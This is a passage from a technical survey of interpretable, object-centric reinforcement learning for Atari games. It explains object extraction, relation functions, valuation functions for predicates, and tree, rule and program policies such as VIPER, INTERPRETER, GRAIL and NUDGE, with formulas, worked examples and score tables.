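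Slot Attention has since become a mainstream approach, according to *QASA* (2026). One successor, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features computed by a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels, which helps with photographs, but its slots still come out in an arbitrary order. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) use DINOSAUR and a related model for simulated robots and keep the order stable by starting each frame's slots from the previous frame's result. They add that most leading methods still struggle to separate complex, realistic scenes into objects.

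### INSIGHT: starting from a segmentation model

SPACE and Slot Attention learn to identify objects from the game's own frames. A pretrained segmentation model, which outlines the separate things in an image, has already learned to do this from other images. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one to build INSIGHT, an agent that chooses actions with an equation over object coordinates.

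Trained agents played each game to produce about 10,000 frames. A segmentation model called FastSAM outlined the objects in every tenth frame, and a tracking model called DeAOT followed them through the frames in between. A program then converted each object's bounding box into a centre, a width and a height, and rescaled these numbers to between 0 and 1. For example, a paddle that stretches from x = 138 to 142 and from y = 88 to 104 has its centre at (140, 96), which becomes (0.875, 0.457) in a frame of 160 by 210 pixels.

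Luo and colleagues did not run these large models during play. They used the recorded boxes to train a small convolutional network with three outputs: whether each object is present, where it is and how large it is. The loss is

L_cnn = L_exist + L_coor + L_size

L_coor = Σ_j c_j · (|x_j − x̂_j| + |y_j − ŷ_j|)

where c_j is 1 if object j is present and 0 if not, and the hats mark the network's predictions. L_size has the same form for width and height. L_exist gives extra weight to rare objects, such as the torpedoes in BeamRider. The presence output matters because the network produces coordinates even for an object that is not there, and the policy could learn to exploit those meaningless numbers.

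In this loss, an error of 5 pixels counts the same for a ball as for a spaceship, so small objects are no longer at a disadvantage. But the network cannot learn to find the ball if FastSAM never outlined it. The small network is also fast. Choosing an action in Pong took 2 milliseconds, compared with 50 for an agent built on SPACE and 40 for one built on slots. At these speeds, processing the 10 million training steps one at a time would take about 6 hours with the small network and almost 6 days with the SPACE agent.

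INSIGHT then continues to train the perception network while the agent learns to play, with the combined loss

L = L_ppo + L_ng + λ_reg · L_reg + λ_cnn · L_cnn

L_ppo is the reinforcement learning loss for a neural policy that shares the perception network's inner layers, so reward can change the coordinates. L_cnn keeps the coordinates near the recorded boxes. L_ng trains the equation to imitate the neural policy, and L_reg keeps the equation short. The table shows the average error for the objects that the policy uses, as a percentage of the frame's width or height.

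| Game | Perception frozen | Perception adjusted during play |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 |

An error of 1.3% in Pong is about 2 pixels horizontally or 3 vertically, which is accurate enough for most purposes. In Freeway, an error of 14.8% is about 24 pixels horizontally or 31 vertically. Over all objects, including those the policy doesn't use, the average error fell in Pong, stayed the same in BeamRider and rose slightly in the other three games. Training with reward seems to have improved the network's accuracy on objects that affect the score and slightly reduced it on the rest.

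This result is reassuring because Koh and colleagues' control experiment had shown that joint training can distort named concepts. In INSIGHT, the coordinates that the equation uses became more accurate instead. This protection against distortion depends on keeping L_cnn in the loss. The evidence is also limited, because Luo and colleagues say that true object positions were not available for BeamRider. In that game at least, the reference was presumably the same boxes that the network had trained on.

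### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so it could in principle return "ball" along with a position. Several recent benchmarks test parts of this ability. *VS-Bench* (2025), for example, shows models a frame of Pong with coordinate axes drawn on it and asks for the score and the positions of the paddles and ball. An answer gets full credit if it is within 10 units of the truth. If those units are pixels, an answer with full credit could still be too inaccurate for the decision tree in the Pong example, whose thresholds are 8 pixels.

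*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) tests models by having them play games. In one condition, the model lists the objects in the frame, with a label, coordinates and a confidence for each, then chooses an action using both the list and the frame. In another, it receives coordinates from the emulator's memory but no frame. Comparing these conditions helps separate errors in detecting objects from errors in choosing actions.

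Judging movement appears to be harder for these models than interpreting a single picture. Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 20 Atari games in *AtariBench* and found that the models often failed to infer which way objects were moving. An object list from such a model might therefore give accurate positions but need speed to be calculated separately.

None of these tests yields a number comparable to SPOC's 77.3. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues at Darmstadt (2026) still call extracting objects from Atari's pixels or memory "a fundamental challenge", and point to recent systems that use pretrained segmentation instead. Running a current segmentation model on the seven games in OCAtari's comparison, with the same matching rule for every method, would show how much of the gap has closed.

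### From boxes to named, tracked objects

To turn a box into an entry in an object list, the extractor has to identify what kind of object the box contains and which box in the previous frame contained the same object. OCAtari's RAM extraction gets both from the game's memory, but a detector like SPACE provides neither.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, added both steps to SPACE with MOC, as part of an agent that runs from pixels to rules. For naming, they used k-means clustering, which sorts the appearance encodings into groups around a set of central points. Each new object gets the label of the nearest central point. This worked well in Boxing, but in Pong the extractor often missed the ball. In Skiing, it handled only about four out of five objects correctly and labelled many trees as the player. A rule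 based on the distance from player to flag would therefore sometimes use the distance from a tree to the flag instead.

A few labelled examples can replace the clustering. Delfosse and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 16 encodings per class from SPACE with MOC. It correctly named 98.6% of the relevant objects in Pong but only 41.0% in Tennis. The continuity loss improved the classifier's accuracy in seven of the eight games. In Space Invaders, accuracy fell from 70.0% without the loss to 66.5% with it. The difference is small, but a plausible reason is that the loss pushes the encodings of any two different objects apart, even when they are identical aliens that should have the same name.

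INSIGHT avoids part of the problem by giving each object a fixed place in the network's output, but someone still has to work out that, say, the fourth and fifth numbers are the coordinates of the agent's paddle. If they get this wrong, explanations of the policy will be wrong too, even if the coordinates are accurate.

Tracking matters because an object's velocity is calculated from two of its positions. Grandien and colleagues used a simple tracking algorithm but left it out of their evaluation of the extractor. In the Pong example, the ball's velocity was (4, 4). If the tracker mistakenly links the ball's old position, (92, 116), to the enemy's paddle at (16, 118), the velocity becomes (−76, 2). Both boxes are in the right place, so the F1 for that frame is perfect, but the object list has the ball moving quickly away from the player.

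## Turning object lists into relations

SCoBots' relation extractor, μ, computes several quantities from the object list, including velocity. Each of its handwritten formulas takes a fixed number of objects, usually one or two, and returns one or more numbers.

The table lists the functions that Delfosse and colleagues used. Objects 1 and 2 are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a prime marks a position one step earlier. The example values come from the Pong frame, with the player as object 1 and the ball as object 2. For some agents, the researchers picked the useful functions by hand. The last column shows the number of games, out of nine, in which they kept each function.

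| Function | Formula | Value in the Pong frame | Games that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along each axis | x₂ − x₁ and y₂ − y₁ | −44 and 24 | 8 |
| Euclidean distance | √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²) | 50.1 | 0 |
| Velocity | (x − x′, y − y′) | (4, 4) for the ball | 4 |
| Speed | √((x − x′)² + (y − y′)²) | 5.7 for the ball | 2 |
| Trajectory | Where object 2's straight path meets or passes object 1 | See below | 1 |
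| Centre | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2) | (118, 108) | 1 |
| Colour | Named colour for the object's red, green and blue values | A name such as "green" | 0 |
| k closest | Keep only the k objects of a class nearest the player | – | 4 |

μ can also pass a property through unchanged, so that a tree can use, say, an object's height on the screen.

The hand-picked sets nearly always included the distance along each axis and never the Euclidean distance. A ball at a Euclidean distance of 50 pixels could be anywhere on a circle around the paddle, so the agent can't use that distance alone to decide whether to move up or down. Euclidean distance is still useful for finding the k closest objects. Only the set for Skiing kept the centre function, presumably because the skier has to pass between two flags and the midpoint is a good target.

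A handwritten formula can still have an unclear name. The SCoBots paper calls the trajectory function a "landing point" in one place and an intersection in another, but describes it as an orthogonal projection of one object onto the other's path. In the Pong frame, the ball's path crosses the player's column at a height of 164, but the point on that path nearest to the player is at 130. A paddle sent to 130 would be 34 pixels from the ball when the ball reached the player's column. Anyone who finds "trajectory" in a tree therefore has to read the code to learn which point it means.

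### From a varying list to a fixed row

Enemies appear and disappear during a game, but a decision tree or a simple neural network needs the same number of inputs at every step. Grandien and colleagues describe how SCoBots deal with this:

1. Before training, a person decides how many objects of each class to allow for, such as one player and two enemies, and each of these gets a numbered name, such as "Enemy1".
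2. Each relation between these names gets a fixed place in the row.
3. In every frame, the program sorts the detected objects by their distance to the player, so the nearest enemy becomes Enemy1.
4. It discards any objects beyond the allowed number.
5. If there are too few objects, it sets every relation that involves a missing one to zero.

"Enemy1" therefore means "whichever enemy is nearest now". Suppose one enemy is 30 pixels away and another is 50. If the first retreats to 52 pixels, the two swap names, and a rule about Enemy1 now applies to the second enemy. In OCAtari's newer layout, each object keeps its own place instead. Either convention works, but a reader has to know which one a rule uses.

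The zeros are harder to interpret because a vertical distance of zero can mean either that the ball is level with the paddle or that there is no ball in the list. In the small Pong tree, setting the distance to zero for a missing ball would leave the paddle still, while setting the ball's coordinates to zero, as in the earlier example, would move the paddle up. A distance of zero is especially misleading for a missing enemy because it places the enemy on top of the player. A separate input that records whether the object is present, like the one in INSIGHT, would remove the ambiguity.

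The row also grows quickly with the number of objects. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n objects, so Pong's three moving objects form 3 pairs, while 20 objects form 190. SCoBots' full set counts each pair in both directions, although the distance from ball to player is the distance from player to ball with the sign changed. With 20 objects, the distances along the two axes would fill 760 places. Delfosse and colleagues report that training with the full set took 25 hours in Seaquest and 21 in Kangaroo, compared with 9 and 6 hours for the hand-picked versions. In Boxing, which has few objects, the training times were almost the same.

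Agents given a shorter row do not always play better. Grandien and colleagues compared the full and hand-picked sets using accurate object lists from OCAtari, with one training run for each setting. After they distilled their larger networks into rules, the agent with the hand-picked set scored 15.0 in Pong, against 4.8 with the full set. In Boxing, it scored 67.2, against 91.2 with the full set. A likely reason for the lower Boxing score is that the hand-picked set left out previous positions and speeds, so the agent could not tell how its opponent was moving.

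### Why trees need relations

The choice of relations greatly affects how readable a tree is. Suppose a tree for Pong receives only the vertical positions of the paddle, p, and the ball, b, both measured down from the top of the screen. Most decision trees test one number at a time, as in "b > 100", but the boundary between "ball below paddle" and "ball above paddle" is the slanted line b = p. As Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg explain in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, a tree that tests one number at a time has to approximate a slanted line with a staircase.

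Suppose the paddle can be anywhere in a range of 160 pixels and an error of 8 pixels, half a paddle, does no harm. The tree can sort the paddle's height into 20 bands of 8 pixels each, then compare the ball's height with the edge of the paddle's band. This takes 39 tests, 19 to separate the bands and 20 for the ball. If the vertical distance is an input, the tree only has to test whether b − p is greater than 0.

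The large tree is still quick to run, because a single decision passes through about six of the 39 tests, but it is hard to read. Each path is a condition such as "the paddle is between 96 and 104 and the ball is past 96", and the reader has to notice that 20 such conditions together mean "the ball is below the paddle".

A tree could instead learn oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) says that tests on a single input are easy to read but may require a deeper tree. According to *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), oblique trees are hard to interpret on most datasets because each test combines so many inputs, although people can still plot a test that uses only two.

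Good oblique splits are also hard to find. Murthy and colleagues calculate that n examples with d inputs allow n × d single-input splits, but up to 2^d × C(n, d) oblique ones, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d examples from n. For 100 frames and the six coordinates of Pong's three moving objects, there are 600 single-input splits and up to about 76 billion oblique ones. Giving the tree a vertical distance as an input means choosing one useful oblique split in advance and naming it.

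Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the relations contribute by removing them. Across nine games, agents with neural action selectors became clearly worse only in Seaquest, while agents with decision trees became worse in six. They attribute the difference to a network's ability to recompute relations internally, which a tree lacks. This is plausible, since the first layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs, and b − p is a simple weighted sum.

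The Seaquest result is puzzling because the hand-picked set for that game contains no relations to remove. The test may have started from the full set in Seaquest. The experiment also measured scores, not readability. In the three games where scores held up without relations, the trees may have used staircases of splits instead.

### Predicates and valuation functions

Agents that use logic rules express relations as predicates, such as left_of(player, ladder). In ordinary logic a predicate is either true or false, but training by gradient descent requires quantities that change smoothly. These agents therefore give each predicate a valuation function, which computes a truth value between 0 and 1 from the objects' properties. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such agent, NUDGE. Its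 function for "closeby" takes the positions of two objects and returns a probability based on the distance between them. A frame then becomes a list of facts with truth values, such as 0.3 for closeby(obj1, obj2).

A valuation function can contradict its label without changing how the rule reads. In *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), whose agent mixes logic rules with a neural policy, one example rule sends Seaquest's submarine up if is_empty(oxygen) is true. A possible valuation function is

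sigmoid((x − α)/γ), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where x is the oxygen level from 0 to 100 and α and γ are constants. With α = 20 and γ = −5, the truth value is 0.88 at an oxygen level of 10 and 0.02 at a level of 40. If a programmer typed 5 instead of −5, the values would be 0.12 and 0.98, and the submarine would surface when it had plenty of oxygen. The rule would still say "go up if the oxygen is empty".

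A person can find that mistake by reading one line of code, but it is harder to find when the valuation function is a neural network that has learned the predicate's meaning.

### GRAIL: learning what "left of" means

GRAIL (Shindo et al., April 2026) learns its valuation functions by playing, because the same phrase has to mean different things in different games. The table applies "left of" to two invented player positions.

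| Game | What "left of" should mean | 40 pixels to the left, 48 above | 40 pixels to the left, 48 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Left of a ladder and on the same platform | False | False |
| Seaquest | Left of a diver, at any height | True | True |
| Skiing | Left of a flag that is still ahead, further down the slope | True | False |

Each valuation function in GRAIL is a small neural network with two inputs:

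v((x₁ − x₂)/W, (y₁ − y₂)/H)

Here (x₁, y₁) is usually the player's position, (x₂, y₂) is the other object's, and W and H are the width and height of the scene. The inputs describe only the objects' relative position, so what the network learns at one ladder applies to every ladder. Each network has about 2,300 weights.

Reward alone does not ensure that a network's output matches its label. Shindo and colleagues point out that an agent could confuse "left" with "right", for example. They therefore ask a language model to write a short program, called a proxy function, for each predicate. The proxy, g, gives a general idea of what "left of" means, and an extra loss penalises the learned function, v, for disagreeing with it:

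L_CA = average of [−g · log v − (1 − g) · log(1 − v)]

The average runs over all the predicates and over a grid of 49 by 49 relative positions. If the proxy gives a truth value of 0.9 at some position, a learned value of 0.9 adds 0.33 to the average there and a learned value of 0.1 adds 2.08. Neighbouring grid points are about 6 pixels apart horizontally and 8 vertically. The full loss is

L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γ_CA · t/T) · c_CA · L_CA

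where L_BlendRL is the reinforcement learning loss from BlendRL, c_CA sets the strength of the alignment, and t is the current training step out of T. With γ_CA = 1, the influence of the proxy fades to nothing by the end of training. With γ_CA = 0, it stays constant.

The agent cannot learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, but it learns those meanings only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues therefore train it in two stages. In the first stage, they remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy and fix the rule weights. The agent trains its valuation functions for 10 million steps, with rewards only for major achievements, such as rescuing six divers. In the second stage, they freeze these functions, bring back the enemies and spend 60 million steps training the neural policy and the module that controls when it is used.

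The next table gives average returns in the simplified games of the first stage.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on pixels | 1,045 | 453 |
| Rules with expert-written functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| Rules with GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Rules with Claude 4 Sonnet's proxies, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Rules with learned functions, no alignment | 1,280 | 953 |
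| GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet's proxies | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL did almost as well as the expert's functions, but only with both the proxies and the learning. In Seaquest, functions learned without any proxy scored 953, about the same as the best version of GRAIL, whose results varied by 162 between runs. A good score is therefore no evidence that a function named "left of" still represents anything like that relation. The average Skiing scores were close together, ranging from −5,492 to −5,021. Both language models are old, and a current one might write better proxies.

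Results on the full games were mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's proxies had the highest return, 8,155, but it reached the top of the level only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert-written functions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert-written functions had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies rescued all six about once per episode.

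### What a rule's wording leaves open

The learned meanings of "left of" differed between games. Shindo and colleagues drew each valuation function as a heat map of its truth value at every player position. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was true in a horizontal band along the ladder's platform. In Skiing, "left of the flag" was true in a diagonal region above the flag, where a skier still has time to steer. In Seaquest, the region where "close by enemy" was true stretched sideways, which suits a game in which enemies enter from the left and right.

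These are sensible adaptations, but the rules don't show them. BlendRL's rules for Kangaroo explicitly required the player to be left of the ladder and on the same floor before going right. In GRAIL, a rule can omit the floor condition and just use "left of the ladder", because the valuation function now checks the floor. A reader who takes that phrase literally will predict the wrong action whenever the player is on another platform.

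In Kangaroo, the agent also reached its goal more often as its functions moved further from the proxies. The everyday meaning was a useful starting point, but the agent had to depart from it to play well, so that meaning was least reliable for interpreting the agent's best policies.

Some departures were plainly wrong. In several examples from Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was also true beside an unrelated ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. Shindo and colleagues report that these errors typically arose when c_CA was too low. They also report that the agents could still achieve reasonable returns, so someone who checked only the rules and the score would have missed the errors.

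A function with two inputs is easy to inspect because one heat map shows everything it computes, which is rarely possible with a neural network. An auditor needs to check the heat maps as well as the rules, since both are part of the policy. Inspection would be harder with predicates that relate three or more objects, which GRAIL has not yet tried. GRAIL also still depends on OCAtari for its object lists and on a language model for its rules.

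A different system that is also called GRAIL changes the meaning of its predicates in another way. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, trained agents to imitate recordings of a person playing Atari games, together with data on where the person was looking. One network estimates the truth of facts such as close(player, enemy) from the pixels, and another predicts where a person would look. The system multiplies each truth value by a gaze score:

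s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the predicted gaze that fall on the two objects. Suppose the enemy is close and the truth value is 0.9. If 20% of the gaze is on the player and 50% on the enemy, s is 0.6 and the value falls to 0.54. If the shares are 10% and 5%, it falls to 0.13, although the enemy is just as close. "Close" has come to mean something like "close and worth looking at".

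The change raised the average score from 2,519 to 6,308 in Asterix, from 454 to 502 in Seaquest and from 24.6 to 30.0 in Freeway. The scores in Asterix and Seaquest varied widely, and all the recordings came from one player. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that predicates, unlike SCoBots' fixed rows, don't require setting a limit in advance or filling empty places with zeros, because a rule about "an enemy" can apply to any number of enemies.

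### EXPIL: inventing new predicates

GRAIL learns the meanings of predicates that already have names. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) also determines which predicates to use. It starts with the distance and direction between two objects and a test for whether an object is absent, then divides the distance and direction into narrow ranges. For Getout, a game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy, it used 100 ranges of distance and 90 of direction. This produced more than 800 candidate predicates, such as "the distance from enemy to player is between 4% and 5% of the maximum".

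To find the useful ones, EXPIL compares them with the recorded decisions of a trained neural agent, the teacher. It gives each predicate two scores for each action:

necessity = average truth value in states where the teacher took the action

sufficiency = average of (1 − truth value) in states where it took another action

If a predicate is true in 60 of 100 states where the teacher jumped and in 10 of 100 where it did something else, its necessity is 0.6 and its sufficiency is 0.9. A predicate that is always true has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, so it can't distinguish states where the teacher jumped from the others. EXPIL keeps the candidates with high necessity, joins ranges for the same objects, and then removes ranges until the sufficiency is high enough.

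One result was a predicate called InvP1, which is true when the distance between the enemy and the player is between 0.04 and 0.08 of the maximum. Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe distance for jumping over the enemy. The name is uninformative, but the definition is exact, so anyone can check whether it holds in a given frame. GRAIL's "left of" has a familiar name, but only the heat map shows its meaning. NUDGE had criticized earlier methods for inventing many predicates without specifying their meaning, a problem that EXPIL's definitions largely fix.

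Its rules are still hard to read. Under one of them, the player jumps if InvP1 is true, the key is absent and the direction to the door is between 184 and 188. The door condition may be useful or may only reflect a habit of the teacher. The policy for Getout has 27 rules, and the policy for Loot, a game of keys and locks, has 101. When several rules apply at once, learned weights determine which one the agent follows, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot give a logical reason for that choice.

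EXPIL's three test games were small, and none came from Atari. In Getout, it scored 13.7, about the same as human players, while a neural agent scored 3.8. In Loot, it scored 4.3, slightly below the neural agent's 4.5. In Threefish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, it scored 0.4, against −0.4 for the neural agent and 2.5 for humans. NUDGE did much worse in Getout and Loot when it had no predicates written for the task.

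Because both scores measure agreement with the teacher, EXPIL will also turn the teacher's bad habits into predicates. If the teacher in Pong followed the enemy's paddle, EXPIL would probably invent precise predicates about the distance to that paddle and give them high scores.

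## Trees, rules and equations that choose the action

The action selector, ρ, is the part of the agent that people read. Researchers have built it as a decision tree, a set of logic rules, an equation or a short program that switches between neural networks. Most of these selectors get their skill from a neural network that learned the game first or learns alongside them, so it matters how that skill is transferred.

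### VIPER: a tree that imitates a network

SCoBots get their decision trees from VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted policies that a computer could check for safety, and trees suit this because they consist of simple comparisons.

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its play and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network never visited and for which there are no examples. An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree play while the network supplies the right answers. VIPER adds a preference for the states that matter most:

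1. The network plays, and the program records each state together with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the records, picking critical states more often.
3. CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees, fits a tree to the training set.
4. The tree plays, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. The program adds these to the records.
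5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the best of the resulting trees.

The probability of drawing a state is proportional to its weight:

w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected reward from state s onwards if the network takes action a and then plays as usual. V\*(s) is the same quantity for the action the network would choose, so the weight is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action instead. Suppose the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle, and the values are 0.8 for moving down, −0.9 for staying still and −1.0 for moving up. The weight is 1.8. If the ball is moving away and the values are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, the weight is 0.05, and the program draws this state one thirty-sixth as often.

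The weighting also improves the theoretical guarantee. Let J be a policy's cost (its total reward with the sign reversed), T the length of the game and ε the weighted training error. Under certain mathematical conditions, the training loop produces a policy with

J(student) ≤ J(network) + T · ε + a roughly constant term

DAgger's bound multiplies T · ε by another factor, which can grow with T because the agent can lose all later reward after one mistake. The theorem motivates VIPER but doesn't apply to it, because VIPER trains decision trees, whose training loss is not convex.

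Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small task in which one policy almost always agrees with the network but earns nothing, because its rare mistake comes at the decisive moment, while another disagrees much of the time and earns nearly the full reward. Fidelity, the share of states in which a tree and its network choose the same action, is therefore a poor guide to how well the tree plays.

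VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes played Pong perfectly from symbolic coordinates. A computer can verify a tree of that size, but a person would struggle to read it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit of imitation, which is that the distilled tree will play badly if a tree can't approximate the network well.

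SCoBots train their networks with PPO, which learns action probabilities instead of Q-values. For such networks, VIPER replaces Q\* with the logarithm of each action's probability. This measures how unlikely the network is to choose an action, which may differ from how much reward the action would lose.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of Pong. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle was initially 8 units long, and a wall replaces the opponent. They wrote the game's rules and the tree as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for a starting position from which the ball would not return to the upper half within 40 steps. The solver found one where the tree missed the ball, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

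They could not do the same for the Atari version because they had no equations for how that game behaves. Instead, they verified robustness, meaning that small changes to the input leave the action unchanged.

Both kinds of proof are about the numbers that enter the tree. If the object extractor misplaces the ball, the tree may miss it even though the proof is correct. A robustness proof covers position errors smaller than the tested margin, but not a missing ball or a paddle labelled "Ball". Bastani and colleagues state that their Pong tree uses symbolic coordinates rather than pixels, a limitation they consider reasonable for safety-critical systems.

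### INTERPRETER: trees that compare any two features

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues present INTERPRETER, a method meant to produce trees short enough to read. It takes object lists from OCAtari and computes the difference between every pair of features, so a tree can test whether the ball is below the paddle without anyone specifying that relation in advance. Tests on these differences are the simplest kind of oblique test, with two inputs and weights of 1 and −1.

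Seaquest's 172 features form 14,706 pairs, and the program ran out of memory with inputs of this size. INTERPRETER therefore starts by removing features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of Pong's paddles. This leaves 54 features in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs. It then fits ten trees with a loop like VIPER's, collecting 10,000 more game steps for each, and turns the best tree into a Python program of if-else statements. The process takes a few minutes.

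With at most 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they imitated in six of eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. In Tennis, no program matched the network. Trees that tested one feature at a time never came close to matching the networks, even with many nodes. Kohler and colleagues also found that trees of equal size played about equally well without VIPER's weighting. They suggest that this could be due to poorly estimated Q-values, the oblique tests or the way they limited the trees' size.

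One of their Pong programs scored 15.5 out of a possible 21. The table describes this program in words. The program itself uses the action names "LEFT" and "RIGHT", which in Pong move the paddle down and up, respectively.

| Position of the ball | Further condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the paddle | Ball well to the left | Up |
| Well below the paddle | Ball further right and very far below | Down |
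| Well below the paddle | Ball further right but not as far below | Stay |
| Elsewhere, on the left | Enemy's paddle above a set height | Down |
| Elsewhere, on the left | Enemy's paddle below that height | Up |
| Elsewhere, on the right | Ball to the right of a diagonal line and at most slightly below the paddle | Up |
| Elsewhere, on the right | Any other case | Stay |

Anyone can use this program to predict the next action, but it is harder to see why it works. When the ball is far below and well to the left, the paddle moves up, away from it. This may do no harm, since the ball still has to cross the screen, but the program does not explain the move. The rows about the enemy's paddle are also odd, because the agent's task is to hit the ball.

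Other tests have no natural meaning. For example, the program for Seaquest subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. INTERPRETER considers every pair of features, and nobody removes the senseless ones, whereas SCoBots only use relations a person has chosen. The same thing happened outside Atari, when Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applied fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program reproduced every decision, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. An agricultural expert still found that the program emphasised sensible features. Perfect fidelity on the tested states does not show that two policies act for the same reasons.

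### How well SCoBots play

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human player. In Kangaroo, random play scores 52, a human scores 3,035 and the guided SCoBot scores 4,050, so the SCoBot's normalised score is 100 × (4,050 − 52) / (3,035 − 52), or 134.

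Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames and averaged results over three runs. "Guided" means a person had pruned the inputs and, in some games, added extra rewards. According to the paper's chart of results, the guided SCoBots are decision trees. "v4" and "v5" are two versions of the game environments.

| Game | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agent, v5 | Pixel agent, v4 | Guided SCoBots, normalised |
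|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 58 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 83 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 1,640 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 111 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 134 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 108 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 12 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | 83 |
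| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 154 |

Boxing shows a weakness of the formula. The human score is only 4.3, so a moderate lead becomes a normalised score of 1,640.

All the SCoBots played on v5, where they did about as well as the pixel agent or better in most games. Their advantages in Kangaroo and Asterix look less certain given the v4 results. In Kangaroo, the guided SCoBot scored 4,050 on v5 and the pixel agent scored 790, but the same kind of pixel agent scored 13,297 on v4. In Asterix, the guided SCoBot scored 5,043 on v5, while the pixel agent scored 2,127 on v5 and 10,433 on v4.

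Unlike v4, v5 uses sticky actions, which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, and each chosen action lasts five frames instead of four. The pixel agent on v4 also trained with rewards clipped to a small range, which often makes training more stable, while the agents on v5 trained without clipping. It is therefore unclear whether pixels are a poor input for Kangaroo or the v5 settings did not suit the pixel agent. Running SCoBots on v4 or tuning the pixel agent for v5 would help to settle this.

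The extra rewards also complicate the comparison. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBot got the same poor score as the pixel agent, and the guided one improved after Delfosse and colleagues rewarded it for approaching the flags and for speed. A pixel agent with the same rewards might also have improved. The scores do support the more modest claim that a readable policy can play most of these games competently.

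### NUDGE: searching for logic rules

NUDGE selects actions with a set of logic rules. Its inputs are an object list and a set of predicates, each with a handwritten valuation function. To build the rules, NUDGE starts from a trained neural network. For each action, it begins with the simplest rules and adds one condition at a time. It scores each candidate rule by how well the recommended action agrees with the network's choices in recorded states, and it extends only the best few because there are too many combinations to try them all. Finally, it assigns each rule a weight and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning.

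A rule's truth value is roughly the product of the truth values of its conditions. Suppose one rule for Kangaroo is "go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor", and its conditions have values of 0.9 and 0.8, so the rule's value is 0.72. A second rule, "punch if an enemy is close", has a value of 0.6. Multiplying these values by the rules' weights, 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, gives 0.36 and 0.54. The agent will probably punch, although someone who read the rules without the weights would expect it to go right.

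The weights can matter even more than this. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), Emunds, Blüml and colleagues print NUDGE's rules for Seaquest. One rule moves the submarine up when a visible enemy is close and at the same depth, and another moves it down under the same conditions. The two rules for missiles conflict in the same way. All four rules are clear, but on their own they do not determine which way the submarine will go.

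### BlendRL: rules mixed with a neural policy

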